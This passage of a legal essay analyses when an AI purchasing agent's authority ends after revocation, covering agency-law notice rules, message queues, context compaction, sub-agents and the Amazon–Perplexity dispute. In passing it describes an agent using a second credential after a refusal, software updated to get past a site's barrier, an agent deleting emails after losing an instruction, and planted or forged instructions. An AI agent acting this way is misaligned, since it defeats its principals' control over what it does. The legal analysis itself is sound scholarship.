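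A more troubling objection is that the analogy could let firms escape liability too easily. Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, observes that a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. An outsider can at least sue a human agent who exceeds that authority, but may have nobody to sue when the agent is software. Chesterman therefore thinks agency law stops being useful at the point where AI systems become fastest, most autonomous and hardest to understand.

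This is a problem for a compromise that Kolt draws from Chopra and White, in which the case for applying agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. The compromise would let firms argue that the agent lacked authority in exactly the cases where they are most likely to need that defence. A court could avoid the problem by borrowing only part of agency law. For example, it might apply the notice rule between the firm and the provider but decide the supplier's claim under the attribution rules. That seems defensible, but the court would need a reason beyond the analogy itself for choosing which rules to borrow.

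### The provider as agent or hidden principal

The provider is usually a company, and a company can be a legal agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes how a customer could be the principal and the provider the agent, with the software as the provider's tool. If the provider exceeded its authority, a court might also consider whether the customer had ratified the transaction.

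*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that the provider of an AI agent is the only plausible agent in the legal sense, and is fully responsible for what the software does. The software cannot be an agent because it is not a legal actor. It also cannot be the provider's subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests above those of the agent who appointed it. An AI agent has no assets to pay a claim, and developers' instructions override users' instructions for safety and security reasons.

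*Agents Aren't Agents* does not treat every AI provider as an agent. In its hypothetical example, a literary agency that uses AI to pitch authors' books to publishers is the authors' agent. But someone who uses the coding assistant Cursor to update a blog has no agent, because the software works under the user's own name. A customer who books a flight through an airline's AI agent is at best a third party. A firm that runs purchasing software on its own computers looks more like the blogger, while a firm that hires a service to buy its parts looks more like the authors. Two firms could therefore use the same model for the same purchases and have different legal relationships with the companies that supply it.

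If the provider is the agent, the ordinary law of revocation applies again. The firm revokes the provider's authority by telling it, and the authority ends when the provider has notice. If the provider runs the message queue, it may have had notice when the manager's message arrived at 10:00:02, whether or not the model had read it. The provider would also owe duties to the firm and have money to pay damages, though its contract may limit what it owes.

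Under § 1.02 of the Restatement, a provider that agreed to act on the firm's behalf and under the firm's control is the firm's agent, whatever the contract calls it. The provider therefore can't avoid being an agent just by stating in its terms of service that it only sells access to software. Control is the harder requirement to meet, because a provider that runs one model for thousands of customers may take instructions from a particular customer about what to buy, but not about how the model works or how quickly it reads its messages.

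Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, treats developers as "shadow principals" because they continue to influence an AI agent while it acts for the user. Their influence is extensive and hard to see, though incomplete. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had also used the term for platforms and advertisers. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a developer who uses instructions the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue. Lee argues that agency law has no adequate tools for dealing with shadow principals, but would adapt existing ones, such as the duty of loyalty, rather than abandon agency law.

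This idea matters for revocation because users can withdraw only their own instructions. The developer's instructions remain in force, and some of them may govern how the software handles a request to stop. If a default setting like the one in GitHub's kit delayed the manager's message, the company that chose the setting helped determine how long the gap lasted. Describing the software as the firm's tool or as its agent leaves this company out. But Lee is proposing a change in the law, and a court applying today's categories would struggle to decide what a shadow principal owes anyone.

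### An airline's chatbot and a shopping assistant

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the idea that a chatbot could be legally responsible for its own actions. As Desai and Riedl recount, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline refused to honour it. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal took this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and held the airline responsible for what appeared on its website. Desai and Riedl see the airline's argument as a warning that treating software like a person could help companies avoid liability.

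The tribunal in *Moffatt* awarded compensation for careless advice and did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract for the airline. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues for going further and holding businesses to their chatbots' promises under apparent authority, because customers cannot tell which promises the business has authorised. The result in *Moffatt* is consistent with both that theory and the simpler view that the chatbot was the airline's tool.

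In 2026, two US courts ruled in a dispute over an AI agent that makes purchases, but they did not have to decide whether its purchases bound anyone. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser assistant that shops on Amazon for its users, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US statute against unauthorised access to computers. Wu (2026) describes the case in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*. In March a federal district court barred Perplexity from using the assistant on Amazon, because Amazon had revoked Perplexity's permission and the users' consent was not enough. In August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated that order. It held that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help, since the software worked through a browser on the user's own computer.

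The two courts thus disagreed about whose permission mattered, and so about the effect of a revocation. If Perplexity is a visitor in its own right, Amazon can shut it out by withdrawing its permission. If the assistant is only the user's tool, the user's permission is the one that counts, and Amazon had not terminated it. Wu thinks where the software runs is a poor test, because providers increasingly run AI agents on their own servers, a situation the Ninth Circuit left open. Wu would presume that an AI agent acts under its user's permission while it is carrying out the user's task, and would drop the presumption once the provider uses the session for its own purposes.

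Congress could let users revoke an AI agent's permission without deciding whether software is legally an agent. The Regulatory Review reports that a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026 would require consumer AI agents to act only with the user's documented, limited and revocable authorization, and to keep records of their actions. Those records would at least help show which orders came after a revocation.

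### The $12,000 order

The AI agent placed its first order at 10:00:40, after the manager's message had entered the queue and before the model read it.

| Legal view | Was there still permission at 10:00:40? | Why the firm would owe the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The software is the firm's tool | The question does not arise | The order was the firm's own act |
| Agency rules apply by analogy | Yes, unless a message in the queue gave the software notice | Actual authority or, if that had ended, apparent authority |
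| The provider is the agent | Yes, unless the message had given the provider notice | Actual authority or, if that had ended, apparent authority |

The firm probably has to pay the supplier on any of these views, because it had told the supplier about the AI agent and did not mention the revocation until 10:45. If the developer is a shadow principal, the firm may be able to share the cost with it, but that does not excuse the firm from paying the supplier. The views differ more on whether anyone disobeyed the manager. A tool cannot disobey. An AI agent treated as an agent by analogy could, but it could not pay for the resulting loss. A provider that had notice at 10:00:02 and let the order go out would have broken a duty to the firm.

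The supplier's position changes if the firm had never dealt with it or told it about the AI agent. If the software is a tool, the firm still owes the $12,000, because the order was the firm's own act. Under agency rules, actual authority would have ended at 10:00:02 if the message gave notice then. There might be no apparent authority either, unless the firm had led the supplier to trust the software in some other way, such as by giving it a company account. Without either kind of authority, the supplier could sue a human buyer for claiming authority that had ended. In *Yonge v Toynbee*, solicitors had to pay the other side's costs for a similar reason. An AI agent has nothing to pay with, so the supplier could recover only if the provider counted as the agent.

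## When does an AI agent have notice of a revocation?

The AI agent still had permission to place its $12,000 order at 10:00:40 if the manager's message gave notice only when the model read it, at 10:01:10, but not if it gave notice on entering the queue, at 10:00:02. The Restatement's rules do not settle which time counts, because they concern people and companies, which have ordinary mailboxes and memories.

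If a court applied agency rules by analogy, or treated the provider as the agent, it would have to decide which event in the software counts as notice. Each of the four kinds of notice in § 5.01 has a rough counterpart in the software.

| Kind of notice | Closest event in software | Time in the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving a notification | The message enters the queue | 10:00:02 |
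| Knowing the fact | The message enters the model's context | 10:01:10 |
| Having reason to know it | Other signs appear, such as a refused credential | None before either order |
| Needing to know it to fulfil a duty | The software should have checked before ordering | Just before 10:00:40, if it had such a duty |

### Messages waiting in a queue

American legislation already deals with unread electronic messages. Under § 15 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a person receives an electronic record when it enters a system that they have designated or use for such records, provided that the system can process it and they can retrieve it. Under Michigan's version, *MCL 450.845* (2000), this is true "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". By this test, the manager's message was received at 10:00:02.

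The section deals with messages between persons, so it applies directly only if another company, such as the provider, receives the message. When a manager writes to software on the firm's own computers, the message in effect stays within the firm. The section also sets only the time of receipt and leaves the effect of the message to other law. *Maryland Commercial Law Section 22-215*, part of a statute on transactions in software and data, goes further and makes receipt "effective" even if nobody is aware of it. The Restatement governs the effect of a revocation, and it treats receiving an effective notification as a form of notice. Together, the Maryland rule and the Restatement would end a provider's authority at 10:00:02, while the message was still unread.

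A revocation message left unread in an agent's queue should count against the company that runs the software around the model, usually the provider, even though the model did nothing wrong. The delivery rule for letters puts the risk on whoever controls the reading. A buyer can open a letter at any time, but a model cannot check its queue at will, because the surrounding software controls when a message is added to its context. The company can decide how often the software checks the queue.

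Hawaii's version of § 15, as reproduced by FindLaw, also requires the intended recipient to have received the record. If the provider is the agent, a revocation message that reaches its queue probably meets this requirement. If a court treated the software itself as the agent, the provider could argue that the message was meant for the model and had not yet reached it.

The provider could also fairly ask for time to process the message, and section 1-202(f) of the Uniform Commercial Code gives organisations that time. A notice that an organisation receives takes effect for a transaction when it comes to the attention of the individual conducting that transaction, or when it would have done so had the organisation exercised due diligence, whichever is earlier. Due diligence means having reasonable routines for passing on significant information and complying with them reasonably well. A letter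 that reaches the mailroom at nine may take effect later for the purchasing department, but it does so by the time a competent mailroom would have delivered it. Payment law similarly gives a bank a reasonable opportunity to act on a cancellation.

An AI agent is not an "individual", so this rule too fits only by analogy, but it suggests a good compromise between the queue and the context, which is to count the message from the moment a reasonably designed system would have put it before the model. If a single tool call took up all 38 seconds in the example, even a good system might not have delivered the message in that time. If the model finished one step at 10:00:20 and began another, it would be hard to defend a system that did not check for new messages in between, at least when the software spends money. GitHub's kit lets a developer mark a message as immediate, so a developer who makes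 a stop message wait for the whole round of work to finish has chosen that delay.

The drawback is uncertainty. Anyone can read 10:00:02 off a log, but experts will disagree about what a reasonable system would have done by 10:00:40. An automatic acknowledgment doesn't help much. Under the Michigan Legislature's text, it establishes that a record arrived but not, by itself, that the content received matches the content sent. It also doesn't show what happened next, as the isolated gateways in Liu, Yu and Zhang's experiment illustrate.

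### Delays in the principal's own system

Suppose instead that the provider supplies the model but the firm runs the queue on its own server, and the server holds the manager's message for a minute. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a record counts as sent only once it enters a system outside the sender's control, or a part of the recipient's system that the recipient controls. While the message is held on the firm's server, it has probably not been sent, because the firm still controls that server.

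The firm could reply that the queue is a system the provider "uses" because the provider's model takes its instructions from it. The wording gives this reading some support. But it would blame the provider for a delay that only the firm could fix, and the reason for the delivery rule supports the opposite reading.

Responsibility for settings is harder to assign than responsibility for servers. If the firm chose a setting that makes the AI agent finish each batch of orders before it reads anything new, the firm should not be able to call the provider's routine unreasonable. If the provider chose the setting and the firm could not see or change it, the provider is responsible for the delay. Where the firm runs everything itself, there is no provider to hold responsible, and early notice helps the firm little because it cannot use a message in its own queue against a supplier who never saw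 it.

### The model's context

A person knows a fact when they are actually aware of it, but most judges would rather not decide whether a model is aware of anything. Stockopedia reported that at a June 2026 hearing about an AI shopping assistant, Judge John Hinderaker wondered whether an AI agent ever has intent, and knowledge raises a similar difficulty. A court could instead use an objective test and treat the agent as having notice once the revocation message enters the model's context. The provider can usually establish that time from its logs.

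A model can overlook one line in a very long input, so having a revocation in its context is not quite the same as knowing about it. Even so, notice should not depend on the model acting on the message, because an AI agent that read the revocation and kept buying would then have authority for every purchase, whereas a human buyer cannot extend their authority by ignoring a dismissal letter.

The model's later conduct can still be evidence of notice. If it writes that it will stop, the message must have reached it in a usable form. If it carries on, that is a reason to check how the message was delivered. A firm that buries "no more purchases" in the middle of a three-hundred-page upload has arguably not given reasonable notice, and I would not expect a court to treat that line like a separate message reading "stop".

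### Refused credentials and other signs

A firm may cancel an AI agent's credential without sending any message. The agent then finds out when a service refuses its next request, and the refusal might give it reason to know of the revocation.

A refusal by itself is weak evidence of revocation. The usual web standard for access tokens uses one error code, "invalid_token", for expired, revoked and malformed tokens, so an AI agent that receives it cannot tell whether its authority was revoked or its token simply expired. The agent has reason to ask what happened, but probably not enough to conclude that the firm wants no more parts.

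Several signs together can be enough to give an agent notice. Suppose the refusal comes just after someone posts a note in the shared project folder that the firm has cancelled the machine it wanted the parts for. A human buyer who had seen both signs would lose authority under the changed-circumstances rule in § 3.09 of the American Law Institute's text. Current models can usually draw this sort of inference from text they are given, so a provider could not easily argue that this was too much to expect of an AI agent.

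How the AI agent responds to the refusal also matters. An employee whose key card stops working can ask at the front desk, but should not climb in through a window. If the agent finds a second credential and uses it to complete the order, the provider will struggle to show that it had no reason to suspect a revocation.

### Checking before an irreversible act

The remaining kind of notice covers facts a person should know to fulfil a duty. A contract can create the duty, for example by requiring the provider's software to check a list of suspended permissions before each purchase. If the software doesn't check it, the provider still has notice of what was on the list.

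Without such a term, the best argument for a duty to check comes from Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the third Restatement. *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (2014) argues that an agent's duty of loyalty sets the standard for reading instructions. The law treats an agent as an extension of the principal, who controls the agent through instructions. A loyal agent therefore follows what the principal wants, so far as the agent can reasonably tell, when interpreting them, and does not exploit loose wording. The principal can also change the instructions at any time, so the agent must go by the principal's present wishes, which matches the timing in § 2.01.

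This argument about interpretation does not by itself oblige an agent to contact the principal before every act. A human buyer who phoned the manager about each box of screws would be useless. But an agent who must act on the principal's present wishes should check them when checking is easy and a mistake would be hard to undo. Both conditions often hold for an AI agent, which can check a queue in a fraction of a second and cannot take back an order that has passed its commit point. Its duty to check should therefore arguably be stricter than a person's.

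In the example, the software should have looked for new messages just before 10:00:40. It would have found the manager's message, which had been waiting for 38 seconds. The provider should therefore have known of the revocation, even if a message in a queue is not yet notice.

A check before each order doesn't close the gap completely, because a revocation can still arrive between the check and the order, even if they are only a tenth of a second apart. The check also can't detect a change of mind that the principal hasn't communicated. Some acts call for more than checking the queue. If the instruction to delete a customer database is three weeks old, a loyal agent would ask a human whether it still stands.

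### A revocation that drops out of the context

The OpenClaw agent that deleted Yue's emails had lost an instruction when the software condensed its context. A revocation can be lost the same way. Suppose the model reads the manager's message at 10:01:10, stops buying and moves on to other work. At noon, the software condenses the context, removing the message but keeping the original instruction to buy parts, and the model places another order.

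The better view is that the agent still had no authority at noon, even though the revocation message was no longer in its context. Notice had already ended the authority. Under § 3.01 only a manifestation by the principal could create it again, and losing a message is not a manifestation by anybody. A human buyer who forgot being dismissed would also lack authority. The model's text at noon may be consistent with permission to buy, but a belief that results from losing the message is not reasonable when the provider decides what compaction keeps.

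So the agent has notice when the message first enters its context, or when it enters the queue if that counts as notice, and the provider bears any later losses. The obvious precaution is to record revocations outside the context and check that record before each purchase.

### Copies and sub-agents

A provider may run thousands of copies of a model at once. The copies have the same trained parameters but separate contexts, so telling one to stop does not inform the others.

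If the provider is the agent, however, every copy is its instrument, and the provider may need routines for passing the message from one copy to another. Section 1-202(f) sensibly limits this duty. An individual in an organisation need not pass information on unless doing so is part of their regular duties, or unless they have reason to know of the transaction and that the information would materially affect it. By analogy, a copy working in the same team as the purchasing copy should pass the message on, but a copy that is drafting the firm's newsletter and knows nothing of any purchases need not. The firm also has to use a sensible channel. If the provider has supplied a stop button, typing "cancel everything" into an unrelated chat window may not be a reasonable way to notify it.

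In the purchasing example, the AI agent had read a message, but the subagent it appointed never received one. With human agents, § 3.15 of the American Law Institute's text makes the subagent an agent of both the principal and the appointing agent. Section 3.10 should then apply to the subagent separately, so that its authority lasts until it has notice. Although the subagent's authority came from the first agent, the first agent's later loss of authority should not change this, because the first agent had authority when it passed on the task and the subagent still reasonably believes that the principal wants the work done. Ending the subagent's authority without notice would bring back the strict approach of *Blades v Free*.

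On this reasoning, the subagent had authority to place the $8,000 order at 10:20. But the AI agent was at fault for not passing on the message, which it had read almost nineteen minutes earlier, at 10:01:10, and § 3.15 makes the appointing agent responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

The result depends largely on who runs the sub-agent. If a second provider runs it, the two companies resemble a human agent and subagent, and notice to one is not notice to the other. If one provider runs both programs, it would be strange to let that provider argue that the message had reached only one of them. Any reasonable routine would have passed the message between them well before 10:20, so the provider should count as having notice for both, and the order was unauthorised. In *Bockhorst*, the Tenth Circuit was similarly unwilling to separate what two departments of an insurer knew.

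### Messages from an unverified sender

A message that says "stop buying" may come from the manager or from a competitor who wants the firm to run out of parts. Attackers sometimes plant instructions in the emails and web pages that AI agents read, so a well-designed agent does not obey everything it reads. A forged message never ends the agent's authority, because only the principal can revoke it. It is less clear when a genuine message takes effect if the agent has to verify it first.

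Suppose the manager's message arrives at 10:00 and the software needs until 10:15 to confirm who sent it. If notice dated only from 10:15, a provider could prolong its own authority by verifying slowly, just as a recipient could by leaving a letter unopened. If notice always dated from 10:00, the provider would bear the risk of every odd message that later turned out to be real. A fair division of the risk would depend on the channel. A genuine message through the agreed channel should count as notice from its arrival. One from the manager's private email account may not be a notification in a reasonable manner, and should count only once the software has confirmed it.

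Even an odd message gives the recipient a reason to inquire. DeMott's argument suggests that, in the meantime, the AI agent can go on comparing prices but should hold back any order it could not cancel. A needless pause delays the purchase of parts by fifteen minutes, whereas ignoring a real revocation could cost as much as the parts themselves. Pausing is riskier when a task is dangerous to leave half done, such as moving a company's data between servers, because a forged stop message could then do serious damage.

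A principal can avoid much of this difficulty by signing revocations digitally, because software can check a signature almost at once. Section 9 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* already lets a party prove who sent a record by showing that a security procedure works. A firm that could have signed its revocation but didn't has weak grounds for objecting to the fifteen-minute delay.

### Telling the company behind the software

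A person who wants an AI agent to stop can also write to the company that operates it. American courts have considered such notices mainly in disputes where a website withdrew access that its users had allowed. The website is not the agent's principal, and it revokes permission to access the site, not authority to act for the user. A shopping assistant can therefore still have its user's authority to buy a kettle after a shop's website has barred it.

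The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), better known as *Power Ventures*. Power ran a site that combined its users' social media accounts, and asked them to promote it to their Facebook friends. Fenwick's *Accessing a Website After Receiving a Cease and Desist Letter* explains that users who clicked a "Yes, I do!" button had arguably given Power permission to use Facebook's computers. Facebook withdrew that permission by letter on December 1, 2008. It also blocked Power's internet address, and Power switched to others.

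The Ninth Circuit held that Power had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but only by continuing after it received the letter. The court dated the revocation from notice to the company, and did not need to ask when Power's software registered it. Breaching a website's terms of use would not have been enough on its own. The court said in a footnote that getting round a blocked IP address would not have been enough either, because someone who meets a block may not realise it is a revocation, or may think it was meant for another person at the same address. This supports treating a refused credential as weak notice and a letter as strong notice.

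Amazon relied on the case in its dispute with Perplexity over the shopping assistant in the Comet browser, after warning the company several times. Amazon's lawyer wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Perplexity had agreed in November 2024 to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief business officer that AI agents had to identify themselves. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19 and contacted Perplexity's chief executive on September 12 and 29. The lawyer's letter, dated October 31, went to the chief executive by email and post and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on November 3.

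The date of revocation is open to argument even when the recipient is a company. Kaba's letter denied permission to "disguised or obscured" AI agents and demanded that Perplexity identify them, so one could read it as setting a condition for access instead of ending it. Amazon also alleges that Perplexity released a new version of Comet within 24 hours of the barrier to get past it. If so, Perplexity could change its users' software within a day and could hardly claim to need much longer to act on a revocation.

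Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts that the district court's March order against Perplexity rested on *Power Ventures*. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court soon put the order on hold. The appeals court vacated the order on August 4.

The August ruling depended on how the assistant works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The user's browser requests pages from Amazon, while the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Perplexity had received many warnings, but the judges treated the user as the one accessing Amazon, so the warnings had gone to the wrong party, at least for a claim under the computer fraud statutes.

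*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as not deciding whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant in other contexts, such as tort. A footnote in the ruling left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service with users. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman suggested that a provider that did more to help its users might at some undefined point become the legally relevant actor itself.

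On September 10 the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has returned to the district court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reported on September 21 that Amazon had filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. This could matter because the August ruling was limited to the record before the judges, which included a description of Perplexity's servers as never directly accessing Amazon's.

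Amazon has also begun to notify users directly. It blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin reports that people who sent Muse to the store saw a popup stating that continued access by an unauthorised AI agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. If the user is the one who needs permission, the popup gives notice to the right person. But a user who leaves an assistant to shop unattended may see the popup hours after the software reads it. Under § 5.03 of the Restatement, what an agent knows generally counts as known to the principal in dealings with outsiders, so Amazon could argue by analogy that the user had notice as soon as the software read the popup.

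## When may outsiders still rely on authority that has ended?

In the purchasing example, the firm probably has to pay for the $12,000 order because the supplier did not hear of the revocation until 10:45. Under § 3.11 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, apparent authority can outlast actual authority, but only while the outsider can reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority.

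The protection can therefore end without any message from the firm. For example, a supplier who reads in a trade magazine that the firm's buyer now works for a competitor can no longer reasonably rely on the buyer's authority to order for the old firm.

It also doesn't cover a shop that has never heard of the firm. If a dismissed buyer walks in and claims to be the firm's purchasing manager, the firm is not bound, because the shop has only the buyer's word for it.

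### Estoppel or ordinary contract

In *The Legal Foundations of Apparent Authority*, Barnes and Oldham describe two explanations of why the principal is bound. One is estoppel, the rule that a person who leads someone else to rely on a statement cannot later deny it. The other is the ordinary contract principle that people must answer for what their conduct reasonably conveys. Barnes and Oldham trace the doctrine through 18th- and 19th-century English cases and favour the contract explanation.

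The choice between estoppel and contract could decide a case when the gap is short. Suppose the manager notices the $12,000 order at 10:01 and calls the supplier, which has not yet packed anything. If the supplier's claim rests on estoppel, the firm may not have to pay, because the supplier has lost nothing by relying on the order. If it rests on contract, the firm has owed the price since 10:00:40, and the call is too late to undo that.

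American courts have tended towards the contract view. In the Oregon Supreme Court's *Cascade Warehouse Co. v. Dyer* (1970), Dyer had sold his business, but it kept its name and staff, and the same purchasing agent kept ordering building materials from a wholesaler that didn't know about the sale. Dyer had to pay, and he asked for a rehearing, arguing that the wholesaler had to prove estoppel. The court refused, reasoning that telling someone "this person may deal for me" has the same effect as offering to deal oneself.

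English judges have relied more on estoppel. legalguide.ie's *Deemed Authority* quotes Lord Blackburn's emphasis on people who acted "upon the faith that the authority continued". It also describes a later case in which a law firm kept presenting a Mr Smith as a partner after he had ceased to be one. A client tried to take advantage of this but failed, because Smith's position was not why he had hired the firm and the mistake had caused him no loss.

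### Old customers who were never told

In *Summers v Solomon* (1857), Solomon's nephew managed his jeweller's shop in Lewes. The nephew regularly ordered jewellery from Summers, and Solomon paid for it. After leaving the job, the nephew went to London, collected more jewellery from Summers in Solomon's name and disappeared with it. The court made Solomon pay because he had led Summers to believe, by settling the earlier bills, that the nephew could buy on his credit, and had done nothing to correct that belief.

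*Scarf v Jardine* (1882) concerned a retired partner, whom the law treats much like a principal who has dismissed an agent. Scarf left a two-man firm and Beech replaced him, but the firm kept its name. Jardine, who had dealt with the firm before and had not heard of the change, supplied it with goods. When he found out, he first claimed the price from the new firm, which was insolvent, and then sued Scarf. The House of Lords agreed that Scarf could have been liable for failing to give notice. But it held that Jardine had to choose between treating Scarf as still a partner and accepting that Beech had replaced him, and that he had chosen the second by claiming against the new firm.

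The facts of *Claflin v. Lenheim* were less favourable to the outsider. Lenheim lived in Great Bend, Pennsylvania, and his brother ran a store for him in Meadville, buying goods from the plaintiffs in Lenheim's name. In July 1867 the store burned down. The plaintiffs sent a man to collect about $8,000, and he saw that no store was running. They later seized some of Lenheim's property to get paid. Lenheim revoked his brother's authority but did not tell the plaintiffs. More than two years later, the brother again ordered goods in Lenheim's name for a store in Meadville, and the plaintiffs supplied them.

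The jury found for Lenheim, and the first appeal court agreed. The brother's job had been to run the existing store, and nothing Lenheim had done suggested that his brother could open another. People who knew of the fire, had closed the account through a lawsuit, and had sold the brother nothing for two years should have asked before giving him credit again.

New York's highest court took up the case in 1876, and its opinion became the standard statement of the rule. An agent's power continues for people accustomed to dealing with the agent until notice of the revocation is "brought home to them", though a jury may infer notice from the circumstances. The New York Appellate Division's *Stevens v. Schroeder* (1899) quotes the passage and reports that Lenheim had to pay. The summary in *Stevens* omits the fire and the two-year silence, so the case sounds much easier than it was. *Claflin* is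 a better authority for the general rule than for how much an outsider may overlook.

The result in *Stevens* was generous to the outsider. Mrs Schroeder had bought a liquor business and kept the seller, Schmitt, as her manager. Schmitt ordered cigars from Stevens and told him he was now acting for her. She later sold the business to Schmitt's wife, and Schmitt kept ordering. The payments now came by check in the wife's name, but Stevens testified that he paid no attention to the signatures. The jury accepted that he had no notice, so Mrs Schroeder owed him for cigars shipped more than seven months after the sale.

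One past transaction can be enough to let an outsider rely on authority that has ended. In *Record v. Wagner* (1957), Record had baled hay on Wagner's farm once, at the request of the man who ran it, and Wagner had paid the bill. By the next summer the man had become Wagner's tenant, but the farm looked the same and Record baled the hay again. The Supreme Court of New Hampshire held that Wagner had to pay the second bill, $172.50, because he had left the appearance of authority in place and told nobody that the authority had ended.

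A seller who relies on an agent's ended authority can lose protection if the buyer's identity has visibly changed. In *Hoppock v. Moses* (New York Court of Appeals, 1872), Curtis Moses had bought goods as another man's agent, then formed a partnership, Moses & Whallon, which bought from the same sellers. The sellers could not hold the former principal liable for the partnership's purchases. A supplier that takes orders by software would find it harder to explain missing such a change than a person would, because a program can compare every name and account number with the last order.

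### Whom the principal must tell

The third Restatement applies a single test of reasonableness to all this. The second Restatement (1958) gave principals more exact rules in §§ 125 to 136. Section 136 required individual notice to anyone who had given or received credit through the agent, to whom the principal had specially introduced the agent, with whom the agent had begun to deal (if the principal should have known of it), or who relied on a document showing the agent's authority. For everyone else, an advertisement in a local newspaper or other suitable publicity was enough. A written notice took effect a reasonable time after delivery, even if the recipient had not read it.

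A principal who had given the agent a power of attorney to show to outsiders also had to get it back, because people who saw it and had no notice of the revocation could rely on it while the agent still had it. In *Doctor v. Gilmartin* (1887), a New York Superior Court case, Gilmartin had once held a valid power of attorney from Gillen. The court saw no reason why sellers who delivered goods to Gilmartin without notice of any revocation should not recover the value of the goods.

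Courts applied the division between old customers and the public fairly strictly. When a mother sold the store that her son had managed for her, the Arkansas courts held that a published notice would have proved only that his authority had ended between the two of them. Creditors who had dealt with him could rely on his authority until they somehow learned that it had ended. The rule protected payments as well as purchases. *Necessity Of Notice Of Termination Of Agent's Authority* describes a land buyer who paid $200 to the seller's former agent, unaware that the man's authority had ended. The court decided that people who knew of a general agency could go on dealing with the agent. By the same reasoning, a customer who pays an invoice to an AI agent that used to collect a firm's debts should not have to pay twice.

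According to *Termination Of Agent's Authority*, a section of an older contracts treatise, an agent authorised to do a single act loses its power once it has done that act, even without notice. This would help a user whose AI agent was authorised to buy one sofa and then bought a second, provided the shop knew the permission covered only one.

The older scheme is still a useful checklist for a firm that uses an AI agent. The firm would write to each supplier that has sold on credit and to any supplier that is negotiating, and it would post a notice for the rest. A human buyer can usually name the suppliers he is talking to, but an AI agent may have opened forty negotiations in a morning, so the firm may have to check its logs to find out whom to notify.

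### German, international and Californian rules

The German rules also depend on how the outsider learned of the authority. Under § 170 of the BGB, if the principal granted the power by telling the outsider, it continues towards that outsider until the principal tells them it has ended. Under § 171, if the principal notified someone of the appointment or advertised it, the power lasts until the principal withdraws that statement in the same way. Under § 172, if the principal gave the agent a written power of attorney and the agent shows it to an outsider, the power lasts until the agent returns the document or the principal has it formally declared void. Section 173 removes the protection from an outsider who knew, or should have known, that the authority had ended.

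UNIDROIT's *Formation and Authority of Agents*, part of an intergovernmental body's model rules for international contracts, applies one test to all these cases. Under article 2.2.10, the end of authority does not affect an outsider who neither knew nor ought to have known of it. In the official comment's first example, a company has advertised its branch manager's powers in a local newspaper, and a similar advertisement in the same newspaper is enough to end them for the branch's local customers. In the second, a sales agent's authority ends because the principal goes bankrupt, and the publicity that bankruptcy law requires is not sufficient notice to a retailer who has repeatedly ordered from that agent. The rule has had little testing, and UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*, a database of decisions on the model rules, lists one case under the article.

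The article also preserves some authority after termination, for acts necessary to prevent harm to the principal. In the comment's example, an agent who has bought perishable goods may still store or resell them after learning that the principal is dead. An AI agent might need the same power if a revocation arrived while it was moving a company's records between servers. But if the agent itself decides which acts are necessary, it could use the exception to keep spending, so a firm would be wise to define those acts in advance.

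The California Civil Code protects outsiders more, because under § 2356(b) only actual knowledge or bad faith defeats their claim. A supplier that should have known the authority had ended, but did not, can therefore still win if it acted honestly. Under that rule, the plaintiffs in *Claflin* would have had a much better case before the jury.

### Credentials as documents of authority

An AI agent's unexpired credential is like a power of attorney that a dismissed agent still holds. The firm arranged for the AI agent to have the credential, knowing that the agent would present it to suppliers. The firm can also cancel it, but a supplier usually learns of the revocation only if someone tells it. In *Walker Bank v. Jones* (1983), the Utah Supreme Court reasoned similarly about credit cards that husbands had kept after their wives withdrew permission to use them.

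How closely a credential resembles a power of attorney depends on what it shows. A signed file reading "this agent may order parts for the firm, up to $20,000, until 10:30" serves the same purpose as a power of attorney. An ordinary access token often shows only that the holder may log in, so a supplier who infers from a login that the holder may spend $12,000 is relying mostly on other things, such as past orders or what the firm said when it opened the account. If the supplier can point to these, it may not need to compare the token to a power of attorney.

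Tokens also differ from paper powers of attorney in how they can be copied. Getting a paper power of attorney back is worthwhile because there is normally one original, and German courts do not accept a photocopy under § 172. An AI agent can delete its copy of a token while another copy remains in a backup or with a sub-agent, so a firm that has only asked its agent to delete the token has not done enough. Cancelling the credential with its issuer is closer to declaring a document void than to taking it back.

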